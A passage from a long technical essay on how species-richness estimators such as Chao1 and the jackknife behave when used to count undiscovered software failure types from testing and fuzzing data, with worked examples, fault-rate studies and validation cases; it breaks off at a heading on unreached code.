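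The mathematics for this case comes from a problem about throwing balls (test runs) into infinitely many boxes (failure types), some much harder to hit than others. The problem is to find how many boxes contain at least one ball after n throws. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007) collected the standard results in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*; many go back to Samuel Karlin. They point out that the Poisson version works even if the probabilities do not sum to one, so it also covers test runs that trigger no failure types or several.

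Let S(n) be the expected number of types seen after n runs. Each type contributes 1 − e^(−np) to it. Differentiating with respect to n gives pe^(−np), and multiplying by n gives npe^(−np), the chance that the type is a singleton. Summing over all types, and doing the same with the second derivative, gives

- E(f_1) = n S′(n)
- E(f_2) = −(n²/2) S″(n)

The shape of the discovery curve therefore determines the expected frequency counts, and so the estimate each estimator gives when applied to those counts. Two shapes are simple enough to work out in full.

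In the first, discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of runs, so that S(n) is b log n plus a constant. (The logarithm is the natural one.) The derivatives give f_1 = b, f_2 = b/2 and, in general, f_k = b/k. Chao1 then adds

b² / (2 × b/2) = b.

Testing e (about 2.7) times as long would also reveal b more types, since log(en) = log n + 1. Chao1's estimate of the number of unseen types therefore equals the number the tester would find by continuing to about 2.7 times the present number of runs, while the true number of unseen types has no limit.

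The first-order jackknife also adds b, and the second-order jackknife adds 2b − b/2 = 1.5b, which is what testing 4.5 times as long would find. The jackknife of order k adds b(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). The guaranteed lower bound that allows k different detection rates adds exactly the same amount, although it uses twice as many frequency counts. Ten rates would raise the addition only to 2.9b, because the sum grows slowly. ACE adds about 0.84b when b is large, less than any of the others.

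The tester's 8 singletons and 4 doubletons are in the 2:1 ratio that logarithmic growth produces. If growth were logarithmic with b = 8, every tenfold increase in testing would reveal about 18 more failure types, without limit. Chao1 would still add only eight undiscovered types to the observed count.

Gnedin and colleagues show that logarithmic growth alone does not make f_1 settle at b. If each type's detection probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, f_1 keeps oscillating. It swings about 11% either side of b when each type is a tenth as likely as the one before, but the swing is too small to matter when each is half as likely.

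In the second shape, discoveries grow as a power of the number of runs, S(n) = cn^α, with α between 0 and 1. The derivatives now give

- f_1 = α S_obs
- f_2 = α(1 − α) S_obs / 2

and the Chao1 total is

S_obs + α² S_obs² / (α(1 − α) S_obs) = S_obs / (1 − α).

The estimate is a fixed multiple of the number of types already seen, regardless of the number of runs. The jackknife estimates are also fixed multiples of that number, with a factor of 1 + α for the first-order jackknife and (1 + α)(2 + α)/2 for the second-order.

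| α | Singletons, share of types seen | Doubletons, share of types seen | Chao1 total ÷ S_obs | First-order jackknife ÷ S_obs | Second-order jackknife ÷ S_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 9% | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 9% | 4.00 | 1.75 | 2.41 |

Suppose α is 0.5 and a tester has found 100 types after 10,000 runs. Chao1 gives 200. After 40,000 runs the tester has found 200 types, and Chao1 gives 400. After a million runs the figures are 1,000 and 2,000. The estimate never gets closer to settling. The bound that allows two detection rates gives 2.67 times S_obs rather than twice S_obs, but it grows in the same way.

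The true number of types is infinite in every row of the table. As α approaches 1, nearly every type the tester has seen is a singleton. The jackknife estimates then approach their ceilings of two and three times S_obs, while the ratio of the Chao1 estimate to S_obs rises without limit.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) notes that under a power law f_1/S_obs converges to the exponent α as the sample grows, so a tester can estimate α from one campaign. The ratio is the slope of the discovery curve on a log-log plot. According to Eriksson, Alexander Corbet, a naturalist who spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya, noticed that this slope seemed to stay constant over time. Statisticians who forecast discoveries far ahead often assume a power law partly for this reason.

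Other tails behave much less regularly. Gnedin and colleagues describe one made of ever larger groups of ever rarer types. In this tail, the expected number of singletons grows without limit, while the number of doubletons, which Chao1 divides by, has an expectation that keeps swinging between nearly zero and very large values.

These results can still describe a real program over a long stretch of testing, even though the program presumably has a finite number of failure types. If the tail continues smoothly down to probabilities of one in a billion, a tester who has made a million runs will see almost the same counts as if the tail continued forever. The estimates begin to level off only when the number of runs approaches a billion.

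### How widely the rates of real faults differ

Few experiments have measured the rates of individual faults well enough to show whether software has tails like these, because testers normally find each fault once and repair it. In the early 1980s a group at Boeing, working under contract to NASA, avoided this problem by restoring the faults and starting the testing again.

Nagel and Skrivan (1982) reported the first of these experiments in *Software reliability*. They concluded that the failure rates of individual errors varied too widely for many popular reliability models to be right. In *Software Reliability*, Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984) extended the work to more programs. Professional programmers wrote code to a fixed specification, and the researchers fed it random inputs and compared its output with that of an older program already in use. Whenever the two disagreed, they recorded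 the error, corrected it and continued until a stopping rule applied. Then they restored the program to its original state and repeated the process, fifty times for each program. Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018) recommends the original report for this reason. It counts the second study and two by other teams as replications, which are rare in software engineering.

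Nagel and colleagues used the fifty repetitions to estimate each error's probability per execution. In D3, a program written in assembly language, they found fifteen errors. The most frequent had a probability of 0.47 and the three least frequent had probabilities of about 0.000004 each, a difference of more than 100,000 times. An average campaign found about eight of the fifteen. Each of the three rarest appeared in only one of the fifty campaigns, so their estimated probabilities are rough.

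Those probabilities make it possible to calculate what Chao1 would give for D3 if nobody repaired the errors and the tester counted repeats.

| Runs | Errors seen | Chao1 total | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 | 14.1 | 15 |

The number of errors found grows roughly logarithmically, with about three more for each tenfold increase in testing, but Chao1's estimate is never more than two above the number already found. The total of fifteen includes only the errors that fifty campaigns revealed. If each campaign counts as one sampling unit, three errors each appeared in exactly one campaign and one appeared in exactly two, so Chao's formula adds about four more, which is also a lower bound.

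The resemblance to logarithmic growth extends beyond D3. In both studies, the logarithm of a program's overall failure rate fell nearly in a straight line as the number of corrected errors rose. A straight line means that each correction removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failure rate, so the rates of the individual errors form roughly a geometric sequence. Lee and Gupta built their model of residual failure rates on this pattern. If the pattern holds, testers find a roughly constant number of new errors with each tenfold increase in runs. But the programs were small, none had more than fifteen listed errors, and Nagel and colleagues found individual rates that departed considerably from the line.

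The rates also depended on how the researchers chose inputs. One error in a program called A3 had a probability of about 0.01 when they drew inputs from a nearly uniform distribution, but it did not appear in any of the fifty campaigns when they used a much less even one. A tester who used only the second distribution would have had no sign that the error existed.

Ed Adams examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used software products over several years and published his analysis in 1984. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reproduces his figures. Adams sorted the faults into eight classes by how long, on average, a user would have to run the product before encountering one. The mean time to failure was 1.58 years for the most frequent class and 5,000 years for the rarest, increasing by a factor of about 3.2 from each class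 to the next.

About a third of the faults were in the 5,000-year class, with little variation across the nine products (31% to 34%). Only 0.4% were in the most frequent class. Cobb and Mills calculated that the two rarest classes contained 61.6% of the faults but caused only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would experience. They used this to argue that testers should choose test cases to match real use, since finding the frequent faults helps users far more. For counting faults, however, the same figures mean that ordinary use rarely triggers most of them.

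Each of Adams's classes covers the same ratio of rates, so under logarithmic growth they would all hold the same number of faults. Under a power law, each class would be larger than the previous one by a constant factor. In his data, the classes grow by a factor of about 2.5 at the frequent end (α = 0.8) but by only 1.2 at the rare end (α = 0.15). Some of that slowdown may occur because the table could not include faults that no user ever reported.

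To test an estimator on such a product, suppose the product has exactly 1,000 faults, distributed according to Adams's average percentages. Suppose also that users report every failure, including repeats, and that nobody fixes the faults. The expected counts then give these totals.

| Combined years of use | Faults seen | Chao1 total | Second-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 | 124 | 104 |
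| 100 | 191 | 372 | 369 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 777 | 864 |
| 10,000 | 954 | 998 | 1,041 |

After 10 years of combined use, the Chao1 estimate is an eighth of the true number of faults. By 100 years, users have met more faults than the 10-year estimate of the total. Chao1 approaches the true number only when the combined use exceeds the mean time to failure of the rarest class. The second-order jackknife ends up slightly too high, for the same reason it overcounted the occasional types in the running example.

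### Rising estimates as a warning

The Chao1 totals in all these tables rise as testing continues, and this is a general property. On expected counts, Chao1 can never fall. When the number of runs increases by a small percentage, the estimated total changes at a rate, per unit of log n, of

f_1 × (3f_1f_3 / (2f_2²) − 1).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used to derive Chao's bound also implies that 3f_1f_3 is at least 2f_2², so the bracket cannot be negative. It is zero only if all the failure types have the same detection rate. This explains why Chao's estimates tend to rise with sample size, as ecologists had noticed. Under logarithmic growth, the estimate rises by b each time testing becomes 2.7 times as long. Under a power law, it rises by the same percentage as the number of types seen.

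An estimate that keeps rising as runs are added is therefore a sign that the current figure is too low. A tester can check for this in existing data by calculating Chao1 from a quarter of the runs, then half, then all of them, averaging over many random selections of runs to reduce noise. If the estimate from all the runs is well above the estimate from half of them, unseen types are harder to trigger than the formula assumes, and the tester should report the latest estimate as a minimum that further testing will probably exceed.

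Chance variation limits how small a rise in the estimate anyone can detect. With 8 singletons and 4 doubletons, the bracket in the formula is positive if two types have appeared three times and negative if only one has, so a single failure type can determine whether the estimate seems to be rising or falling. Chance variation can also make Chao1 fall from one stage of a real campaign to the next.

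Fuzzing practitioners more often watch the discovery curve. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a rule of thumb from a 2010 talk by the security researcher Charlie Miller, that testers have fuzzed enough when the curve flattens. It also mentions an earlier run of 27 million inputs whose curve never flattened. The curve is a mixture of exponentials, one for each detection probability. In the post, a single exponential fitted and extrapolated real curves reasonably well, and three fitted almost perfectly. But a single exponential, like Chao1, treats all the remaining bugs as equally easy to find. A bug too rare to appear during the run barely affects the fit. The post therefore says that its method cannot predict the total number of bugs that fuzzers could discover in a product.

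A steady Chao1 estimate has the same weakness. Suppose each of the sixty rare types in the running example has a probability of 0.0000001 instead of 0.00001. On expected counts, the Chao1 total is then 39.9 after 1,000 runs, 40.0 after 2,000, 40.0 after 5,000 and 40.1 after 10,000, although there are still 100 failure types. Even after 100,000 runs, more than half of testers would not have seen any of the sixty. The estimate is correct for the types that this much testing can reach, but a tester who sees it level off cannot know whether there are others.

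So a rise indicates that types are missing, but types can also be missing without one. In Nagel and colleagues' program E1, for example, six errors turned up in at least 49 of the fifty campaigns. The least frequent of the six had a probability of about 0.00035 per run. A seventh error, about sixty times rarer than that, turned up in just one campaign. If a tester had made 30,000 runs without repairing anything, each of the first six would have appeared about ten times or more, but the seventh would not have appeared in roughly 84% of such campaigns. In those campaigns, the list would normally have contained no singletons or doubletons, so Chao1, ACE and both jackknives would have given exactly six. The tester would have needed about 120,000 runs for an even chance of seeing the seventh.

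## When the estimate is not even a lower bound

Chao1 was too low for all the long-tailed systems, so a tester could at least have reported it as a minimum. That use depends on several conditions. The tester needs enough data for f_1 and f_2 to be close to their expected values, and has to recognise every repeat of a failure as a repeat. The runs must be independent, and the detection probabilities must stay constant, or at least not change in response to what the tester finds. If a condition is not met, the estimate can exceed the true number of failure types or fall even further below it.

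| What goes wrong | f_1 | f_2 | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance, few types appear exactly twice | little changed | too low | too high |
| The tester logs repeats of known failures as new | too high | unchanged or too low | too high |
| The tester discards failures seen only once | zero | unchanged | no higher than the list |
| A failure makes its own recurrence more likely | too low | usually too high | too low |
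| A failure makes its own recurrence less likely | too high | usually too low | too high |

### Too few doubletons

The estimate from a single campaign can exceed the true number by chance, mostly when f_2 happens to be small, because the formula divides by it. With eight singletons, the formula adds 8 unseen types if there are four doubletons, 16 if there are two and 32 if there is only one. In the system with 100 failure types, about 9% of campaigns have at most one doubleton.

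With very little data, a single observation can change the estimate severalfold. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers have six different meanings. One appears eight times, two appear twice and three appear once, so Chao's formula adds 2.25 unseen meanings. If one of the meanings that appeared twice had appeared only once, and the most common one nine times, the formula would have added 8. If one of the meanings that appeared once had appeared twice, and the most common one seven times, it would have added 0.67.

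Chao's formula estimates the total number of unseen meanings. In the example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, the estimate is 2.25, which is far too low because the example assumes 21 unseen meanings. They describe the estimate as an overshoot because they expect only about one new meaning in the next five answers.

### Repeats logged as new failures

One bug can crash a program at two different lines, and a tester who sorts crashes by line will then record two failure types. Suppose this happens g times, each time to a repeat of a common failure. Every false type adds one to S_obs and one to f_1, so the Chao1 total rises by

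g + (2f_1 g + g²) / (2f_2).

Because of the g² term, each further mistake adds more error than the last. The results below are for the tester with 33 types, 8 singletons and 4 doubletons.

| False singletons | Types on the list | f_1 | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 37 | 12 | 55 |
| 8 | 41 | 16 | 73 |
| 13 | 46 | 21 | 101 |

Thirteen mistakes among about 221 detections are enough to push the estimated total above the true 100, even though the estimate began far too low. Where Chao1 is nearly exact, one mistake is enough to make the estimate too high. For the system with only forty types, Chao1 calculated from expected counts gives a total of 39.9, and a single false singleton raises it to 43.0.

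A misfiled repeat inflates the estimate more if it belongs to a type seen only twice. That type then also becomes a singleton, so f_1 rises by two and f_2 falls by one. The tester's total rises from 41 to 50.7, compared with 44.1 when the repeat belongs to a common type.

More testing makes the problem worse, because false singletons accumulate with every detection while genuine ones become doubletons. If the tester misfiles 1% of detections, 1,000 runs produce about two false singletons and 10,000 runs about 22. After 10,000 runs on the system with 100 types, a typical tester has seen all forty easier types, five rare types once each and no type exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of 55. Adding the 22 false types raises the estimate to 418.

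Microbiologists have the same problem on a larger scale, because an error in reading a DNA sequence can look like a new species. In *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Chiu and Chao (2016) simulated communities of 2,000 species in which a tenth of the sampled individuals were misread as new species. The number of singletons, f_1, kept rising with the sample size, whereas without errors it eventually fell. Chiu and Chao suggest using this difference to detect errors, and a tester who records f_1 over time could do the same. But f_1 also keeps rising for as long as anyone is likely to test if the tail thins out as a power law, so a rising f_1 is a reason to recheck the list, not proof of mistakes.

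Bug databases can also produce too many singletons by keeping one entry per bug and discarding the repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that their method needs a record of encounters rather than a list of distinct bugs. If a tester treated 33 entries from such a list as 33 singletons, the bias-corrected formula would give a total of 561 bugs.

Statisticians call an excess of types seen exactly once "one-inflation". In *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation*, Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden (2018) warn that it can make Chao's estimate much too high. Confidence intervals do not protect against this. In the simulations in *Two-step semiparametric empirical likelihood inference from capture-recapture data with missing covariates* (2025), which used a different estimator, even the lower confidence limit was above the true population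 size far more often than it should have been when the excess was ignored.

The right correction depends on where the excess comes from. *On the equivalence of one‐inflated zero‐truncated and zero‐truncated one‐inflated count data likelihoods* gives the example of drivers caught drink-driving once, some of whom may have done it several times without being identified. Those drivers are real people, so they belong in the total. A misfiled crash, however, adds a failure type that doesn't exist, and the tester has to remove it.

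Removing every singleton doesn't solve the problem either. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used…*, object that popular sequencing software deletes singletons by default and that many researchers then still calculate Chao1. Without singletons, f_1 = 0 and the formula adds nothing to the observed count. A tester who dismissed the eight failures seen only once as glitches would report 25 types.

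### Estimating how many singletons are genuine

If the tester can't tell which singletons are false, the higher frequency counts give some indication of how many there should be. The inequality that keeps Chao1 from falling on expected counts also sets a minimum for the number of singletons:

E(f_1) ≥ 2[E(f_2)]² / (3E(f_3)).

Chiu and Chao start from this bound and use the Good–Turing method to estimate how far it falls short. For large samples, their estimate of the true number of singletons is

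2f_2²/(3f_3) + 2f_2 × (f_2/(3f_3) − f_3/(4f_4)).

They then put this number in place of f_1 in Chao's formula and adjust S_obs to match. One example is a sample of viral DNA from pig faeces with 9,988 sequences and 8,833 apparent taxa, of which 8,025 appeared once, 605 twice, 129 three times and 41 four times. They estimate 2,831 singletons, which lowers the Chao1 total from 62,057 to 10,261. The true number is unknown, and two other methods designed for such data gave 1,990 and 846,113.

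In simulations, the estimated singleton count was close to the true one in most cases, but too low for small samples from very uneven communities. The method also needs far more data than most testers have. With four types seen twice and one seen four times, it estimates 19 singletons if one type has been seen three times, but only 7 if two have. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights* adapts the method for insect samples because it could give negative numbers when data were sparse.

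A more basic problem is that very rare types and recording errors both add singletons and almost no doubletons. After 10,000 error-free runs on the system with 100 types, the expected number of singletons is 5.4, nearly all of them rare types. Chiu and Chao's formula, applied to the expected values of f_2, f_3 and f_4, gives 0.8 instead. Using 0.8 lowers the Chao1 total from 92 to 42, because the correction removes most of the evidence that the rare types exist.

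Willis (2016), in *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons*, took a similar approach, fitting a curve to the ratios of successive counts (f_3/f_2, f_4/f_3 and so on) and extending it back to f_1 and f_0. She tested it on simulated populations of 5,000 types, nearly all of which appeared in the sample. Chao1's typical error was about 6 types with correct counts, 264 when she doubled the singletons, and 163 when she removed 80% of them. Her method ignores f_1, so its error was about 83 in all three cases. This makes it a useful check on whether the singletons are distorting an estimate, but Willis advises against using it to draw conclusions about diversity. She says that estimating richness without a reliable singleton count is "essentially impossible".

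### When one failure affects the next

The derivation of Chao's bound also assumes that a type's first appearance does not affect its later ones. *singleRcapture* (2024), which documents software for estimating hidden populations, calls this assumption naive for records of people, because someone the police have caught may be in prison and unavailable for a second capture. Similarly, a bug that is repaired after it first appears may not appear again.

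In a system with only the twenty occasional types, each with λ = 1, Chao1 is exact if the runs are independent. If each type's detection probability instead changes after its first appearance, the expected number of unseen types stays the same, because nothing changes until a type appears, but the other expected counts change.

| Probability after first appearance | f_1 | f_2 | Chao1's unseen types | True unseen types |
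|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.65 | 3.89 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Stays the same | 7.36 | 3.68 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Halves | 9.55 | 2.58 | 17.6 | 7.4 |

Halving the probability makes the supposed lower bound 2.4 times the true number. Repairs can inflate the estimate even more. Suppose programmers fix half the failure types in the running example as soon as they first appear. Of the 25 types that the tester would otherwise have seen more than once, about 12 become singletons, and two of the four doubletons remain. With 20 singletons and two doubletons, Chao1 estimates a total of 133 types.

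If a failure leaves the program in a bad state, so that the next run fails in the same way, the repetition pushes the estimate down rather than up. If every failure recurred exactly once like this, no type would be seen only once, and Chao1 would return the 33 types already seen. A tester who can't restore the program between runs can group neighbouring runs into blocks and record only whether each type appeared in a block. This reduces the problem if the bad state lasts only a few runs.

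Dependence between failure types does less harm to Chao1. If a single cause triggers five types together, all five may become singletons at once, so f_1 varies more from campaign to campaign. But the expected counts stay the same, because they are sums over types. Dependence matters more when estimating the chance of finding anything new. If one input reaches ten new pieces of code, f_1 rises by ten, although only one input found anything new. Lee and Böhme (2026) found in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that Good and Turing's estimate of this chance is substantially too high when it ignores such links.

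### Probabilities that change during testing

A change in the detection probabilities does not by itself invalidate the lower bound. Suppose a tester changes the mix of inputs every week according to a plan made in advance. Each type's count is still approximately Poisson, with λ_i now equal to the sum of its detection probabilities over all runs. The inequality holds for any set of rates, including these. The estimate of the missing mass, f_1/n, is less robust to such changes, because next week's inputs may be quite unlike the average.

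The estimate may not be a lower bound when the probability of encountering a failure type depends on what testing has already found. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that some bugs hide others, which nobody can encounter until a programmer repairs the first. Each repair can therefore increase the number of detectable failure types, so an estimate applies only to the version of the program that produced the data.

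Greybox fuzzers are designed to change the probabilities. They record which code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and alter those to make more. (A blackbox fuzzer generates inputs without this feedback.) Many of the altered inputs reach the same new code again, so a singleton soon becomes a doubleton, much as in the first row of the table above. Others reach nearby code that was previously almost inaccessible, so the fuzzer finds more than its earlier counts implied. Both effects make Chao1 too low, whereas a fuzzer that avoided code it had already reached would make the estimate too high.

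Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, call the effect of coverage feedback "adaptive bias". They measure it as the difference between the number of new program elements that a greybox fuzzer and a blackbox fuzzer discover with their next input. Earlier work found that the bias shrinks as a campaign continues, but they warn that it might level off or grow again.

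### The f_1 = f_2 rule

Early in a campaign there are more singletons (f_1) than doubletons (f_2). Attanayake and colleagues examine a proposal that coverage feedback should have little influence by the time the two counts become equal, and that f_1 should be at least as large as the number of unseen types from then on. They trace the proposal to Liyanage's 2023 thesis, *Quantitative Decision-Making for Automated Software Testing*. If it were true, testers would have an upper bound on the number of unseen types, which test data normally cannot provide. They could fuzz until f_1 = f_2, estimate how much code is reachable, and stop when they had reached it.

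The rule does hold on expected counts when all S types have the same detection probability. In that case

- f_0 = S e^(−λ)
- f_1 = λ f_0
- f_2 = λ² f_0 / 2

so f_1 and f_2 are equal when λ = 2. At that point f_1 is twice f_0. Further testing increases λ, and with it the ratio of f_1 to f_0, so f_1 remains an upper bound.

With unequal probabilities, the exact version of Chao's inequality shows what the rule requires. The true number of unseen types is 1 + CV² times Chao1's estimate, f_1²/(2f_2), where CV² measures how much the rates differ, with most weight on the types that testing is likely to miss. When f_1 = f_2, this becomes

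f_0 = (1 + CV²) × f_1/2.

f_1 is an upper bound at that moment only if CV² is at most 1. CV² is zero when the probabilities are equal. A tester can't check whether this condition holds, because CV² depends on f_0.

The rule fails, for example, in a system where 20 failure types each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another 1,000 types each have a probability of 1 in 100 million. After about 2,000 runs, the expected numbers of singletons and doubletons are both about 5.4, so the rule puts the number of unseen types at about five. In fact 1,003 types are unseen, and CV² is about 370. More testing makes the supposed bound worse. After 10,000 runs, the expected number of singletons is about 0.1, but almost all of the 1,000 rarest types are still unseen.

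The rule can also fail in the system with 100 types, because real counts vary randomly around their expected values. If the counts always equaled those values, f_1 would stay above f_2 until about 200,000 runs, when the rule would give a correct upper limit of 16 for the eight types still unseen. But near 3,000 runs the expected values of f_1 and f_2 are 4.7 and 4.5, and in about half of campaigns f_1 will be no larger than f_2. The tester will then conclude that at most about five types are missing, when 59 are missing.

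Attanayake and colleagues acknowledge that some programs may never reach f_1 = f_2, but expect such cases to be rare. The counterexample reaches it quickly and still breaks the rule. They have designed two experiments to investigate whether real programs behave like the counterexample. Their paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before collecting the results. It concerns code coverage, so the "species" are program elements, not failure types.

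One planned experiment will compare runs of AFL++, a successor to the fuzzer AFL, on real programs with and without coverage feedback. If feedback causes the bias and has stopped mattering when f_1 = f_2, the two versions should give similar estimates of the total reachable code. Similar estimates could still be wrong, since both versions could miss the same rare elements.

The other experiment will therefore use ten generated parsers (programs that check whether text follows a grammar) in which the researchers know how many elements are reachable. They plan 30 trials per program, each lasting seven days, or up to fourteen if f_1 and f_2 are not yet equal, and will compare twelve estimators, including Chao2, both jackknives and ICE. Accurate estimates on the parsers, together with agreement between the two versions of AFL++, would be strong evidence for the rule. If the estimates were accurate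 but the versions disagreed, something other than coverage feedback would have to explain the difference. If the estimates were wrong and the versions agreed only after the point where f_1 = f_2, that point would be the wrong moment to stop.

Neither the report nor the slides from March 2026 contain results. A later paper from the same group, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), does not test the rule. It fits six families of distributions to data from seven programs. The best-fitting family estimates reachable code no better than the existing methods, whose estimates the researchers describe as often too high.

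## How the estimators did where the truth was known or later emerged

Checking an estimate of unseen types requires knowing the true number, which is unknown for most populations. Researchers have tested estimators by fencing in rabbits, sampling a city's taxis, planting known defects in documents, and running fuzzers long enough for the number of types found to exceed earlier estimates. In these tests, Chao's estimator and the jackknife were more often too low than too high. Which came closer depended largely on how much of the population the sample had already reached.

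### Rabbits and taxis

W. R. Edwards and L. L. Eberhardt put 135 wild cottontail rabbits in a four-acre enclosure and set traps on 18 consecutive nights. The traps caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. Edwards and Eberhardt published these results in 1967, and twenty years later Chao applied her formula to them and got 76 + 43²/(2 × 16), or about 134. A method that assumes all rabbits are equally easy to catch gave 96. Burnham and Overton's third-order jackknife gave 159, and the interpolated version they preferred gave 142. Chao's error of one rabbit was partly luck, since the 95% interval for her estimate runs from 103 to 202.

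A. D. Carothers provided a larger test in 1973 with a capture–recapture experiment on Edinburgh's 420 taxis. Chao used 14 subsets of Carothers's data, each with five samples. Six of these subsets show the range of results.

| Taxis seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Jackknife | Chao | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 65 | 12 | 192 | 253 | 420 |
| 81 | 73 | 8 | 217 | 414 | 420 |
| 83 | 78 | 5 | 233 | 691 | 420 |
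| 136 | 109 | 24 | 325 | 384 | 420 |
| 172 | 116 | 48 | 346 | 312 | 420 |
| 187 | 135 | 42 | 407 | 404 | 420 |

The jackknife estimates for the 14 subsets ranged from 192 to 407 and averaged 285, and all were too low. Chao's estimates ranged from 253 to 691 and averaged 399, with five above 420. The 95% intervals for Chao's estimator contained the true number in 13 subsets, while those for the jackknife contained it in only one.

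The jackknife had little chance of reaching the true number here. With five samples, none of Burnham and Overton's formulas can give more than three times the number of taxis seen, and in ten of the subsets that number was below 140. Chao's formula has no such limit, but its estimates are less stable. The estimate of 691 depends on five taxis that were seen twice. If one of the 78 taxis seen only once had been seen a second time, the estimate would have been 577.

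Chao's average was also close because her 1987 formula leaves out the factor (n − 1)/n. Including it lowers the estimated number of unseen taxis by a fifth when there are only five samples, but makes almost no difference after a thousand runs, so leaving it out won't help most testers. Without the factor, the formula isn't a lower bound even on expected counts. If all taxis were equally easy to spot, it would overestimate the number of unseen ones by 25%. With the factor, the average over the 14 subsets falls from 399 to 343.

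### Simulated populations

Chao also simulated eight populations whose members differed in how easy they were to catch, and ran each one 100 times with five, seven and ten samples. These are the average estimates for four of the populations.

| Capture probabilities | True number | Jackknife, 5 samples | Jackknife, 10 samples | Chao, 5 samples | Chao, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.02, half 0.08 | 400 | 229 | 340 | 405 | 355 |
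| Five equal groups, 0.01 to 0.09 | 400 | 229 | 347 | 398 | 345 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 | 200 | 112 | 189 | 212 | 176 |
| Between 0 and 0.2, concentrated near 0 | 200 | 95 | 152 | 193 | 152 |

With five samples, the jackknife's averages were only 48% to 57% of the true number, while Chao's were almost perfect but, oddly, got worse with more data. In the first population, the expected counts after five samples give a total of 355, or 302 with the missing factor. The actual average was higher, at 405, because some runs happened to have few doubletons and so produced very high estimates. With ten samples such runs are less extreme, and the average shows the shortfall that heterogeneity causes.

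In the last row, which has the most animals that are nearly impossible to catch, both methods' estimates were still about a quarter too low after ten samples. Chao's 95% interval contained the true number in 86% of runs with five samples but only 74% with ten, because the interval had narrowed around an estimate that was still too low.

In *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model*, Chiu (2023) ran larger simulations to track how the two methods performed as the sample grew. Each population had 1,000 species, and Chiu drew 1,000 samples of each size.

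| Species probabilities | Individuals sampled | Species seen | Chao1 | First-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 | 633 | 1,006 | 1,002 |
| All equal | 2,000 | 864 | 1,001 | 1,135 |
| Exponentially distributed | 1,000 | 500 | 755 | 750 |
| Exponentially distributed | 8,000 | 890 | 948 | 990 |
| Proportional to 1/i^0.9 | 1,000 | 389 | 786 | 629 |
| Proportional to 1/i^0.9 | 2,000 | 574 | 900 | 862 |
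| Proportional to 1/i^0.9 | 4,000 | 772 | 971 | 1,040 |
| Proportional to 1/i^0.9 | 8,000 | 923 | 994 | 1,081 |

In the last population, the jackknife started far too low, passed the true number at a sample size between 2,000 and 4,000 individuals, and ended 8% too high. Tested only where it crossed the true number, it would have looked excellent. Chiu concludes that it is unbiased only within a limited range of sample sizes. Chao1 approached 1,000 from below in both of the unequal populations, but its intervals often missed the true number. When the probabilities were exponentially distributed, the 95% interval contained the true number in almost none of the samples of 1,000 individuals and in 24% of the samples of 8,000.

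### Defects in inspected documents

In a software inspection, several people read the same document separately and note the defects they find, so the sampling units are inspectors. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Professionals had read requirements documents into which the experimenters had put back 15 to 29 defects that developers had originally made. Briand and colleagues treated the documents as eight cases, formed every possible team of two to six inspectors for each, and compared the estimates with the known number of defects.

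Most estimates were too low. The median jackknife estimate was 52% below the true number with two inspectors and 28% below with three. Much of this shortfall comes from the jackknife's formula, which limits the estimate for two inspectors to 1.5 times the number of defects they found. A pair that finds half the defects will estimate at most three quarters of the true number.

Briand and colleagues considered a median error above 20% too large to be useful. They advised against using any of the methods with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended the jackknife with a model in which some defects are easier to find than others, because allowing for this difference improved the estimates significantly. Accounting for inspectors' differing skill added little, but all the inspectors were professionals from one mature organisation, and the result might be different for a team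 with trainees.

Chao's estimator had about the same average error as the jackknife with four and five inspectors. Briand and colleagues preferred the jackknife because Chao's estimators sometimes gave extreme results, and because the formula they used fails when no defect was found by exactly two inspectors.

| Situation | Jackknife gave no estimate | Chao gave no estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four inspectors | 0.5% | 12.8% |
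| Four or more inspectors | 0% | 3.9% |
| Four inspectors, fewer than 12 defects | 1.1% | 20.2% |

A tester could avoid these failures by using the bias-corrected form, but the estimate is then often very high, as it was for testers with no doubletons in the running example.

If an estimator is usually too low by a similar amount, one could use its shortfall on past projects to scale up the next estimate. Briand and colleagues tried this with teams of two and three, correcting each document's estimate by the median error on the others. The median error across all documents fell almost to zero, but individual estimates that had been far too low stayed much too low, and those that had been nearly right became much too high. The correction also multiplied the jackknife's variance by 3.7 for teams of two. The shortfall on one document was a poor guide to the shortfall on the next, as one would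 expect if detection probabilities vary more in some documents than in others.

### Code that fuzzers had not yet reached

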